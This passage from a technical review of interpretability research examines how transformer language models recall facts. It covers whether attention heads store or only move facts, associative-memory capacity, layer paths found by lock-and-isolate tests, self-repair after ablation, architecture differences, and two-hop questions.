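On the first disputed point, the evidence leans towards attention carrying the subject's attributes. The subject's vector makes many of them available, and GPT-2 XL's heads usually carry a prominent one. Heads also carry names, as with Nokia, and Lv and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that carry country names. The distinction between names and attributes may also be less sharp than the accounts suggest, because a vector that contains "Paris", "iron" and "tower" more or less identifies the Eiffel Tower.

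The second point is harder to judge because the methods aren't equally able to detect steering. Attribution graphs can't show it at all, and *InversionView* was poorly suited to detecting it, whereas Kamath and colleagues looked specifically at attention scores, where steering would occur. The older models appear to rely more on summation and the newer ones show clearer steering, but none of these studies applied the same test to both.

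A suitable test would use two prompts that differ only in the relation and put it after the subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The vectors at "Tower" are then identical in both. Researchers could run one prompt while forcing every head's attention from the last token to the subject to take the values it had on the other, and rescale the remaining weights so that they still sum to 1. The two accounts, in their pure forms, predict different answers:

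| Attention to the subject from | Everything else from | Steering | Summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| country prompt | country prompt | France | France |
| city prompt | country prompt | Paris | France |
| country prompt | city prompt | France | Paris |
| city prompt | city prompt | Paris | Paris |

A real model would probably fall in between, so the useful measure is how much the difference between the "France" and "Paris" logits changes in each case. Niwa and colleagues ran a similar experiment but didn't change only the attention.

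The swap would have to cover all heads at once, because if it covered only a few, the others could compensate. Kamath and colleagues saw this when they changed the attention scores of selected heads in another prompt. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Facts about the tower can also reach "of" through "country" or "city", so a second version should also swap how those tokens attend to the subject.

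If the answer follows everything other than the swapped attention, that would be evidence against steering. It wouldn't prove summation, because a late MLP layer that turns the subject into the requested attribute would give the same result. To tell summation from this MLP explanation, researchers could repeat the test and also take the MLP outputs at the last token from the other prompt. They could also use people who were born in one country and live in another, like the invented Ada and Ben. Separate votes can't get all such cases right, so the attention swap would show whether the model combines person and relation by steering.

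## Whether attention heads store facts or only move them

When a head attends to "Tower" and raises the logit of "France", the head's weights may store the link between the tower and the country. Alternatively, an earlier MLP layer may have added "in France" to the vector, and the head only moves that information. "Stored in attention" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

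### What "stored in attention" can mean

Suppose the vector at "Tower" is the sum of a part $t$ that identifies the Eiffel Tower and a part $f$ that represents being in France. A head that gives this vector all its attention writes

$$W_{OV}(t + f) = W_{OV}\,t + W_{OV}\,f$$

If $W_{OV}\,t$ points towards the output vector of "France", the head maps the subject to its attribute, and its weights contain the fact. If only $W_{OV}\,f$ points that way, the head reads out an attribute that earlier layers supplied. Both types of head can write the same output, but the first needs a link for each landmark, while the second can use one link from "in France" to the word "France" for every French landmark.

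A more practical definition is that a head stores a fact if changing the head changes the fact the model recalls. Heads that contain a fact and heads that only move it could both meet this definition, since a model can lose a fact when the only route to it is damaged.

Most descriptions of recall assign storage to the MLP layers. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) is a recent philosophical statement of this view. In his account, attention routes information between tokens, while MLP layers retrieve the facts. Beckmann concedes in a footnote that heads can also recall facts through their value and output matrices, but adds that these matrices hold only a fraction of the heads' parameters. In a standard layer of width $d$, the value and output matrices have about $2d^2$ parameters, compared with $8d^2$ in the MLP. If both stored facts equally efficiently, heads could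 hold a substantial share of the facts, up to a fifth.

Beckmann also notes that one can describe any matrix multiplication in two ways. Each output can be a combination of many inputs, or each input can scale a stored vector, which he calls feature recall. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so he suggests an empirical measure to separate them. For output feature $k$, with $w_{ik}$ for the weight from input feature $i$,

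$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

A value near 1 means that one input accounts for most of the effect, which he takes as a sign of recall. The measure is only a proposal, and it can misclassify facts that share an answer. If a head linked 100 landmarks to "France" equally strongly, the ratio would be 0.01, which would count as combination even though the weights contained 100 facts.

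### Inferring what a head does from its weights

A head that maps subjects to attributes should show this in its weights. Geva and colleagues found a matching head for 30% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the search to all the heads of six models, without starting from particular prompts. Their method, MAPS, calculates

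$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

where $E$ holds the token embeddings and $U$ is the output matrix. As in the one-layer model, each entry links a source token to a word's logit, here with source tokens in the rows. To test for a relation $R$, such as country to capital, they use a list $D_R$ of word pairs $(s,t)$ and calculate

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|} \sum_{(s,t) \in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\right]$$

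This is the share of pairs for which $t$ is among the $k$ highest entries in the row for $s$. The value of $k$ is 10 for most relations and models, and 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. This is a low threshold, since five correct capitals are enough for the 32 countries in Pythia's list, but some heads score far higher.

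Five of the 20 relations concern knowledge about the world. The table gives the number of heads that pass and the best score of any head.

| Relation | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 (97%) | 5 (49%) | 26 (87%) |
| Country to language | 30 (86%) | 5 (31%) | 28 (67%) |
| Object to category, as in "tiger" to "animal" | 19 (74%) | 0 (15%) | 13 (52%) |
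| Product to company | not tested | 1 (18%) | 3 (36%) |
| Worker to workplace, as in "chef" to "kitchen" | 8 (29%) | 0 (10%) | 5 (31%) |

Elhelo and Geva tested whether such scores could arise by chance by replacing the heads' weights with random matrices that had the same mean and spread. In five of the models, no random matrix passed. In GPT-2 XL, 5 of the 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 real heads.

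If the output vectors of "Paris" and "France" are similar, a head that only copies "France" might raise the score of "Paris" enough to pass the check. A random matrix can't show how often this happens because it scrambles such similarities. A matrix that only copies would be a better baseline.

They also ran the models to test whether the scores computed from each head's weights predict its behaviour. On prompts such as "This is a document about England", they checked whether each head's output at "England" promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between these results and the scores was 0.85 for capitals, but less than 0.5 for companies and workplaces.

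The causal test removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 in most models, by setting their outputs at the last token to zero. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Removing the highest-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on control tasks (89% before and 90% after). For languages, accuracy fell from 100% to 8%. The drops were often smaller in the Llama-3.1 models.

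The model clearly needs these heads to name capitals, but that would also be true if they only read out capitals that earlier layers had supplied. The scores don't distinguish storing from reading out either. For every model except Llama-3.1 70B, the researchers first passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer. If that layer adds "Paris" to the vector for "France", a head that reads it out gets the same score as one that stores the link between the two.

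Llama-3.1 70B provides better evidence that heads store facts, because its best head promotes the right capital from the country's raw embedding for 87% of the countries. Lv and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale with head L9H8 in GPT-2 small. But training also shapes the embeddings, so the embedding of "France" may already contain information about Paris. The embedding matrix would then store part of the fact, a possibility that debates about attention and MLP layers tend to leave out.

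Names made of several tokens have no row in $M$, but the scores from single-token names usually still predicted what heads did with them. In 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation, the correlation was about the same as for single-token names or higher. Since no single token identifies these subjects, the heads must rely on earlier layers to assemble the name, even if their own weights then map the country to its capital.

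A head can also contain an association without helping the model recall it. In GPT-2 XL, 19 heads have weights that lower the logit of the capital of the country they attend to. Elhelo and Geva found such suppressing heads for many relations.

The lists contain only a few dozen common pairs of single tokens per knowledge relation. The results are good evidence that many heads contain general mappings such as country to capital, but they provide little evidence about whether those heads store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

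### How a matrix can hold many facts

In theory, one weight matrix can hold a surprisingly large number of facts. A linear associative memory stores each fact as an outer product, a matrix made from an input vector and an output vector, and adds them all together. With $e$ for subject vectors and $u$ for output vectors, a memory for two capitals is

$$W = u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^T + u_{\text{Tokyo}}\, e_{\text{Japan}}^T$$

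Suppose all the vectors have length 1, the two output vectors are at right angles, and the vectors for France and Japan have a dot product of 0.6. Then

$$W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}}\,(e_{\text{France}} \cdot e_{\text{France}}) + u_{\text{Tokyo}}\,(e_{\text{Japan}} \cdot e_{\text{France}}) = u_{\text{Paris}} + 0.6\, u_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

"Paris" gets a score of 1 and "Tokyo" 0.6. The overlap between the countries produces some interference, but the right capital still wins.

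Interference grows as the matrix stores more facts. Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$. Most unrelated facts therefore change a wrong answer's score by about $1/\sqrt{d} \times 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/d$. Since these changes have random signs, $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays well below 1 when $N$ is well below $d^2$. The matrix has $d^2$ parameters, so its capacity grows roughly in proportion to its parameter count.

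*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves this up to logarithmic factors. A matrix of rank $m$, such as the OV matrix of a head with $m$-dimensional values, can store about $md$ associations. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, $m$ is 64 and $d$ is 768, so $md$ is about 49,000, although the logarithmic factors make the real limit lower. An MLP layer with $m$ neurons can also store about $md$ associations.

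The result for the linear memory assumes that every subject has a different answer. When subjects share answers, the guaranteed capacity can fall to about $d$. This matters for facts about where landmarks are, since the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are both in France.

Nichani and colleagues then consider facts with a subject and a relation. Their model has one attention layer followed by an MLP, and its input hides one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens. With $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, there are $SR$ facts. They prove that the model can recall every fact if either the attention layer or the MLP has enough parameters. In both cases, the number needed is roughly proportional to $SR$ under certain conditions on the model's dimensions.

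In their attention-only solution, a head's OV matrix maps the subject to the sum of all its possible answers, and the relation to the sum of all answers that fit it. For "France" and "capital", "Paris" scores 2 because it appears in both sums. Answers that appear in one sum, such as the president of France or the capital of Japan, score 1. This is essentially the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, with the facts stored in attention.

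It works because the proof assumes that no two relations share possible answers. This assumption rules out people like Ada, who was born in one country and lives in another.

In the solution with an MLP, attention passes on the subject and the relation unchanged, and the MLP layer looks up the answer. This is closer to Merullo and colleagues' account. The heads still need a combined width of roughly $S + R$ to pick out the right tokens, so a large MLP layer can't fully replace attention.

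When Nichani and colleagues trained such models on 1,024 facts, they could replace MLP parameters with attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as there were enough attention parameters. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) also found that attention can memorise associations by itself. At equal parameter counts, accuracy increased linearly with size in its attention-only model but not in its model with an MLP. These results show that heads can store facts, but large language models have both attention and MLPs, and Nichani and colleagues leave open which one those models use for a particular fact.

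### Learning to use facts that an MLP layer already holds

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* assumes the opposite, that an MLP layer already stores all the facts. The model still has to identify which fact a prompt requires. In one example, the prompt pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, and the model must complete the pair for Marie Curie by inferring that the relation is nationality and then retrieving Poland.

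The proof covers a single attention head with two examples in the prompt. All token vectors are at right angles to one another, the MLP layer stays fixed, and training changes only how attention depends on position. The training data also includes the relation as an intermediate answer. The paper proves that without these intermediate answers, this partly trained model's accuracy can't exceed one third.

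Training leads the head to give equal weight to the two tokens within a pair but different weights to different pairs. Suppose Einstein and Germany each get weight $p$, while Newton and England each get $q$. Some other relation might link Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. Working through the paper's MLP construction, the score of the right relation exceeds that of this swapped one by

$$4p^2 + 4q^2 - 2(p+q)^2 = 2(p-q)^2$$

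If all four tokens got the same weight, the two relations would tie.

The number of training examples needed grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of the logarithm) with the number of stored facts, and eight examples were often enough in experiments. Similar attention patterns appeared when the researchers trained the MLP layer on the facts beforehand instead of constructing it. Attention that depends only on position can't contain facts about Einstein, so the attention here clearly learns to use knowledge without storing it. But the design guarantees this, so the result doesn't show where a model would store facts if training could change every part of it.

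### What models learn first

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this kind of learning from the start. They trained small transformers, by default with eight layers and 44 million non-embedding parameters, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models on each person's attributes using sentence templates not used for that person in training, so repeating a memorised sentence wouldn't be enough.

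The models first learned which answers are common for each attribute. Their performance then plateaued for a long time at the level of an ideal model with no information about individuals, before they began to learn facts about each person. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. Nichani and colleagues describe a similar stage in their one-layer model, which first learns to answer a question about France's capital with a random capital.

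Zucchet and colleagues suspected that models spend the plateau learning where to attend. They saved a model at different points in training, then trained a new model with the saved model's attention weights in place of its own. The new model had no plateau when those weights came from after the saved model's plateau. Weights from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the early model attended to the words that name the attribute and neglected the person's name.

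Their explanation is that training adjusts parameters by sending error signals back from a wrong prediction to the components that contributed to it. If the position that predicts the birthplace barely attends to the name, few of these signals reach the name's tokens, and the layers there learn little about the person. Attention to the name gradually increased during the plateau.

This experiment replaced attention weights but let the new model learn its own value and output (OV) matrices. It therefore shows that learning where to attend limits how fast the model learns facts, but not whether the model stores them in MLP layers or OV matrices.

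A second result has the same limitation. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a model on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps. Attention patterns stayed very stable, so the researchers mostly ruled out attention and attributed the loss to the MLP layers. A toy model made only of an MLP forgot in a similar way. But stable patterns are evidence only about the QK circuit, and the OV matrices could change a great deal without affecting where the heads attend. Some of the damage could therefore be in the OV matrices.

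### Freezing and swapping components

Another way to locate storage is to prevent part of a model from learning. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small models on 262,144 pairs, each matching a key to one of 512 values. The pairs were random, so the models had to memorise them. Each pair holds 9 bits of information, since $\log_2 512 = 9$.

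| Version | What stays at its random starting values | Accuracy | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 100% | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | Query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| MixiT | Attention weights, which are the same for every input | 67% | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | MLP layers | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the MLP layers reduced memorisation by far the most. Part of the drop came from having only half as many trainable parameters, but the amount stored per parameter also fell by more than half. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do most of the memorising, with help from attention.

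The version with frozen MLP layers still reached 19% accuracy, compared with about 0.2% for guessing, so it must have stored the pairs it recalled in its attention matrices, embeddings or output matrix. Freezing the query and key matrices removed only 8% of the trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points, so learned attention seems to help the other components store more.

A head would need its value matrices to store an association between a subject and an attribute, but none of these versions froze only those matrices. They remained trainable in both Frozen-QK and MixiT. The comparison therefore tests how useful learned routing is, and whether MLP layers matter, more directly than it tests whether heads store facts.

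In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained one-layer models on random 100-bit sequences, then on new sequences until the models had forgotten the old ones. When they combined the new attention weights with the old MLP weights, the models predicted the old sequences better than chance, without further training.

The paper also trained linear classifiers to identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences a model was reading. Early in training, classifiers using attention outputs already exceeded 80% accuracy, while those using MLP outputs never reached 50%. This suggests that attention learns a general way to represent a sequence, which the MLP layer can use to look up the next bit.

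The swap is good evidence that the old MLP weights still stored some of the sequences, but it doesn't rule out that the attention weights stored some too, especially since recall was only partial. Combining the old attention weights with the new MLP weights would test this more directly. Random bits also have no subjects, relations or shared attributes, so these models had no general mapping to learn, such as country to capital.

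### What editing can show about storage

Changing a fact by editing a component does not prove that the component stored it. As described earlier, Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing hardly predicts which MLP layer is best for editing a fact in GPT-J. Redundant storage could be one reason, but the two methods also have different goals. Tracing is meant to restore the true answer when noise has been added to the subject, while editing is meant to produce a false answer when the subject is clean.

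Hase and colleagues tried to close this gap with several other editing tasks. In one, called fact forcing, the edit has to make the model give the true answer when noise is added to the subject, as in tracing. Tracing results were related to editing success on this task, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

In the ordinary editing task, there was also little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

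$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Edit success averaged 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. Such high success rates left little room for ease of editing to vary with where a fact is stored. But the researchers found the same mismatch with other measures, editing methods and models, so the high success rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

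Associative memory theory helps explain why editing works at so many layers. ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, adds one outer product to a weight matrix. This can work in any matrix that receives a distinctive vector for the subject, whether or not the matrix held the old fact. The mismatch Hase and colleagues found between tracing and editing results therefore doesn't refute the view that MLP layers store facts. It also isn't direct evidence about attention, because both the tracing and the edits covered only MLP layers.

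The same reasoning applies to heads. Editing an OV matrix so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome would show that the head can store such a fact, which the theory already implies. Deleting a link would be more informative than adding one. In the two-capital example, subtracting $u_{\text{Paris}}\, e_{\text{France}}^T$ removes the link from France to Paris and leaves Japan's link to its capital in place.

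The best subjects for testing whether a head stores facts would be ones that share an answer, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. If a head stores the Eiffel Tower's location, it should be possible to delete that link without changing the model's answer for the Louvre. If the head only reads out "in France", both answers depend on the same link, and deleting it should make the model worse at locating either one. Elhelo and Geva's experiments can't distinguish these cases because they removed whole heads, along with everything those heads store or carry.

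## Whether recall follows one fixed route

Most of the experiments described so far were designed to locate where a model carries out some part of recall, usually on the assumption that every fact takes the same route: early layers fill the subject's vector with attributes, the relation reaches the last token, and the last token then extracts the answer. An average over a thousand prompts could show this pattern even if individual facts took different routes, or if one fact had several.

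### The layers that a fact needs

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process the subject before a model can complete a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They applied two operations, which they call lock and isolate, to the subject's vectors.

Locking the subject at layer $\ell$ copies its vectors from that layer into every later one:

$$x_e^{\ell+k} \leftarrow x_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

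Here $e$ stands for the subject's tokens. Other tokens can still attend to them, but later layers can no longer change them. The subject needs no further processing after the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German", which is layer 9 in the paper's illustration.

Isolation tests which of the layers up to that point are needed. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The researchers choose a set of layers, called a path, and run the Merkel prompt with these changes:

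1. The first layer on the path receives the embeddings of "Angela Merkel".
2. Each later layer on the path receives the output of the previous path layer, even if the two are far apart.
3. Every skipped layer receives the vectors for Bill Gates.

To find a short path, the researchers skip as many layers as possible at each step. If the model still answers "German", it can do without the skipped layers. In the illustration, sending Merkel's embeddings straight to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English". Sending them to layer 4 works, and the output of layer 4 can then jump to layer 8. The search ends when the latest output on the path passes the lock test.

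They applied this to 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, all with one-token answers that the model gets right. To look for alternatives, they repeated the search and let paths continue into later layers. The table gives averages, except in the rows with percentages.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer after which the subject needs no more processing | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps on the usual path, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
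| Usual paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps on the alternative path, including the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The models have 32 and 36 layers, so the usual path ends early in both, although a few facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20. The paper's title calls retrieval non-contiguous, which describes Qwen much better than Llama. Two thirds of Llama's usual paths skip no layers, and the average path skips only 0.7.

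Path length also varied between relations. In some cases, a broad attribute such as a continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as a company's headquarters, but the ranking differed between the two models.

### What counts as another route

The alternative paths work when researchers force the model to use them. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model uses these deeper layers for recall in an ordinary run, and suggest the paths could be remnants of training.

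The depth at which recall happens also depends partly on the method. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the skipped layers the latest vector from the path instead of the vectors for Bill Gates. The alternative paths then ended about three to four layers later, but the number of steps hardly changed, so the amount of processing may depend on the fact itself.

Several paths needn't mean several mechanisms. Suppose six layers each add 1 to the lead of "German" over "English", and the model needs a total of 3 to overcome the misleading information about Gates. Any three layers would then form a path from which no layer could be removed without the total falling below 3. There would be 20 such paths but only one mechanism, spread over six layers.

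Some of the results are consistent with this. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the usual path to the end of the alternative one produced another working path. The paper concludes that facts are distributed across layers, which seems well supported. The search is greedy and looks for only two paths per fact, so it probably misses many others.

This may help explain why tracing and editing point to different layers. An edit could succeed at any layer the path depends on, even if that layer holds only part of the fact.

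### Reading the subject before it is finished

The lock test leaves the subject's earlier vectors intact, so later tokens may already have read from them. Hochman and colleagues therefore also tested each path's final vector alone, copying it into all later layers and filling the earlier ones with vectors for the other subject. Llama then failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%, so the final vector is often not sufficient for recall. It is almost always necessary, however, because the models failed on more than 99% of facts when the subject's vectors were replaced from that point onwards.

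One reason is that attention also reads the subject at earlier stages. The researchers gave a layer on the path the wrong subject as input but restored its correct output, so the only thing that changed was what later tokens could read at that layer. For 50.1% of facts in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer on the usual path had to pass correct information to later tokens. This was more common for longer paths.

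About 15% of all paths needed it at layer 0, where the subject's vectors are still raw embeddings. The researchers had not expected this, because the model should not have computed the attribute yet. Later tokens might pick up part of the subject's name at that layer. Attention heads may also read an attribute directly from an embedding, as Elhelo and Geva found for capitals in Llama-3.1 70B.

In these tests, the vectors for Bill Gates not only lack information about Merkel but also supply evidence for "English", which the correct vector then has to outweigh. In another test, the researchers avoided this problem by copying the final vector into every layer, including the early ones. Llama still failed on 37.0% of facts and Qwen on 62.7%, but the early layers received vectors in a format they don't normally see. The exact failure rates are therefore hard to interpret, but the tests do show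 that extraction can start before enrichment has finished, so the two stages overlap.

The researchers also checked whether the path passes through a vector that contains the subject's full name. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into an unrelated prompt and lets the model describe what it represents. For names with several tokens, they could decode the full name somewhere along the usual path in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The method can miss a name encoded in another form, but recall doesn't seem to require an explicit representation of the full name.

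### Self-repair at the last token

Models also have some redundancy at the last token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They ablated one layer at the last token by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. They measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original answer before and after the ablation.

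*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* reports that ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

The MLP layers also compensated. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top word, and they lowered it less after an ablation had already reduced it, as if this effect weakens when the model is less confident. This restores part of the logit, but it isn't another way to retrieve the fact.

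These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention supplied more of the compensation after ablations in earlier layers, but after ablation at layer 23 nearly all of it came from the MLP layers. The 70% figure therefore overstates how much a second retrieval route contributes.

Self-repair makes direct logit attribution and ablation give different estimates of a layer's effect. Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit of "France". If the layer is removed and later layers restore 70% of the loss, the logit falls by only 0.9. Ablation alone would therefore underestimate what the layer does in an ordinary run. McGrath and colleagues found that for most prompts and layers, the effect of ablation was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large.

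Self-repair also affects attention knockout. If researchers block attention from "of" to "Tower" in layers 10–15, heads in layer 17 may copy the same information. This could be one reason Geva and colleagues found larger drops with wider windows. Like leakage through other tokens, self-repair makes a small drop harder to interpret than a large one.

It isn't clear why models learn this. An earlier suggestion was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can compensate. They studied whole layers in a single model, so they can't tell which heads act as replacements, or whether the same heads do so for different facts.

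### Differences between architectures

Several of the main results on recall come from GPT models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* repeated causal tracing on 17 models from four families, with 100 correctly recalled facts per model. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen models and models distilled from them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

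A follow-up test had a different result. The researchers restored the subject's vector but kept one type of layer at its corrupted values, much as Meng and colleagues had. They targeted the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention kept corrupted | MLP kept corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
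| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on MLP layers as much as Llama does and on attention the least of the models tested. The paper argues that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route around a blocked attention layer. It gives more weight to a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token to zero and counts words related to the subject in the resulting projection. Removing early attention in the Qwen models greatly reduced this count.

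That drop is more simply explained by early attention's role in putting the parts of a name together than by facts stored in attention. Without that step, the MLP layers would look up the wrong thing. The results were not consistent within model families. Removing early attention also caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, and early attention mattered in GPT-2 Large when the researchers restored its outputs. The results are decent evidence that models differ in how much they rely on early attention, but weaker evidence that the model family determines this.

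In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. In standard attention, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use, several heads share keys and values but keep separate queries. Venkatesh removed heads from each model in order of importance until accuracy on simple facts had fallen by 80%.

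On facts that every tested size of Pythia recalls correctly, this took 135 heads in Pythia-160M, 50 in Pythia-1.4B and 93 in Pythia-6.9B. The paper's table lists one head for each of the three Qwen2.5 models, but its text gives eight for the smallest. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the decisive head was in layer 0.

Part of the contrast comes from how the paper counts heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 heads per layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables six heads at once, which is still far fewer than 50. The number for Pythia also depends heavily on the choice of facts. For Pythia-6.9B, it fell from 93 to 4 when Venkatesh used all the facts that this model knows, including harder ones.

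A bigger problem is that the damage may not be specific to facts. In the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models, the most important head for facts shares its keys and values with the most important heads for a different task, choosing the right name to complete sentences such as "John gave a mango to". If the model needs this part of layer 0 for almost everything, removing it would ruin recall without showing how recall works. The control experiments removed heads in other layers, so they show that layer 0 is unusual but not that it has a special role in recall. Measuring how well the damaged model predicts ordinary text would help settle this.

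Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and tokenizers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shared keys and values, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B use grouped-query attention too, but Hochman and colleagues still found alternative paths for most facts in both. Both results can be true because the alternative paths skip layers only at the subject's tokens and leave attention at the other tokens in place.

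### The order of the steps

In a prompt such as "Mozart's mother is", the model can't choose between "Maria" and his father, "Leopold", until it processes "mother", which comes after the name. It is unclear how much of the recall happens from that token onward.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, traced 889 questions of this form through Llama 2 7B. For components in late layers, they measured how much adding a component's output $v$ to its layer's input $h$ raises the log-probability of the answer $w$:

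$$\log p(w \mid h + v) - \log p(w \mid h)$$

For MLP neurons in earlier layers, they measured how strongly each one activates the important attention components that come later.

They found enrichment and extraction at the subject, as the usual account describes, and then again at the relation and the last token. MLP and attention components in roughly layers 7–20 turn "Mozart" into features that could lead to either parent. Components in layers 20–31 then combine those features with "mother" to produce "Maria". At the relation and last tokens, the right parent's lead over the wrong one begins to grow only after the model has extracted the subject's features.

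This supports the general order, but the last stage is more than simple extraction because deep MLP layers also process the combined information. The layer numbers also depend heavily on the method. Hochman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B finishes processing the subject's own tokens after layer 4.6 on average, far earlier than layer 20, but Yu and colleagues included the attention components that read those tokens later. The models and most of the prompts also differ.

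Most prompts in Hochman and colleagues' study state the relation before the subject, so the relation can already influence the subject's vector. They found no strong trend when they compared these with prompts that put the subject first, but they had few subject-first prompts. The early end point they report for the subject may therefore apply mainly to prompts that state the relation first.

### Questions that need two facts

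If models retrieve facts mainly in early layers, they should have difficulty with questions that depend on two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon before it can name Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridging entity, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut. For example, a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might simply associate the song with her. They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts separately.

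Patchscopes decoded the bridging entity (Lennon in the example) at the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridging entity first appeared there at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly. The final answer appeared at the prompt's last token at layer 13.5. This order fits the model resolving the bridging entity first and then using it to find the answer.

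The researchers suspected that models fail when the bridging entity appears only after the layers that store the next fact. In Llama 3 8B, the entity appeared three layers later on failed questions than on successful ones. But the average difference was small in some models, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the entity appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

Their main test of this idea is back-patching. They run the prompt once and save a vector from a later layer, then run the prompt again and insert that vector at the same token in an earlier layer, so the model can use the early layers again. This corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and token.

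These figures are an upper estimate of what the method can achieve, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. With so many attempts, some corrections could come from disturbing a model that was already close to the right answer. Testing unrelated disturbances of a similar size would show how often this happens. The results still suggest that the model often has the necessary knowledge but fails to apply it in a single pass.

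In these experiments, the predicted word on correctly answered questions was the top word in an MLP layer's output more often than in an attention layer's output in all six models. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The second step may not be the cause of this difference, since the models also differ, but it does give the MLP layers near the end a fact to look up.

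Yu and colleagues studied the opposite word order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is "Leopold". They tested Llama 2 7B on 568 such questions about people, comparing three possible answers to each. The model favoured the right answer in 52.3% of cases, the bridging entity (Mozart's mother, "Maria") in 42.4%, and the answer that skips a step (Mozart's own spouse, "Constanze") in 5.3%.

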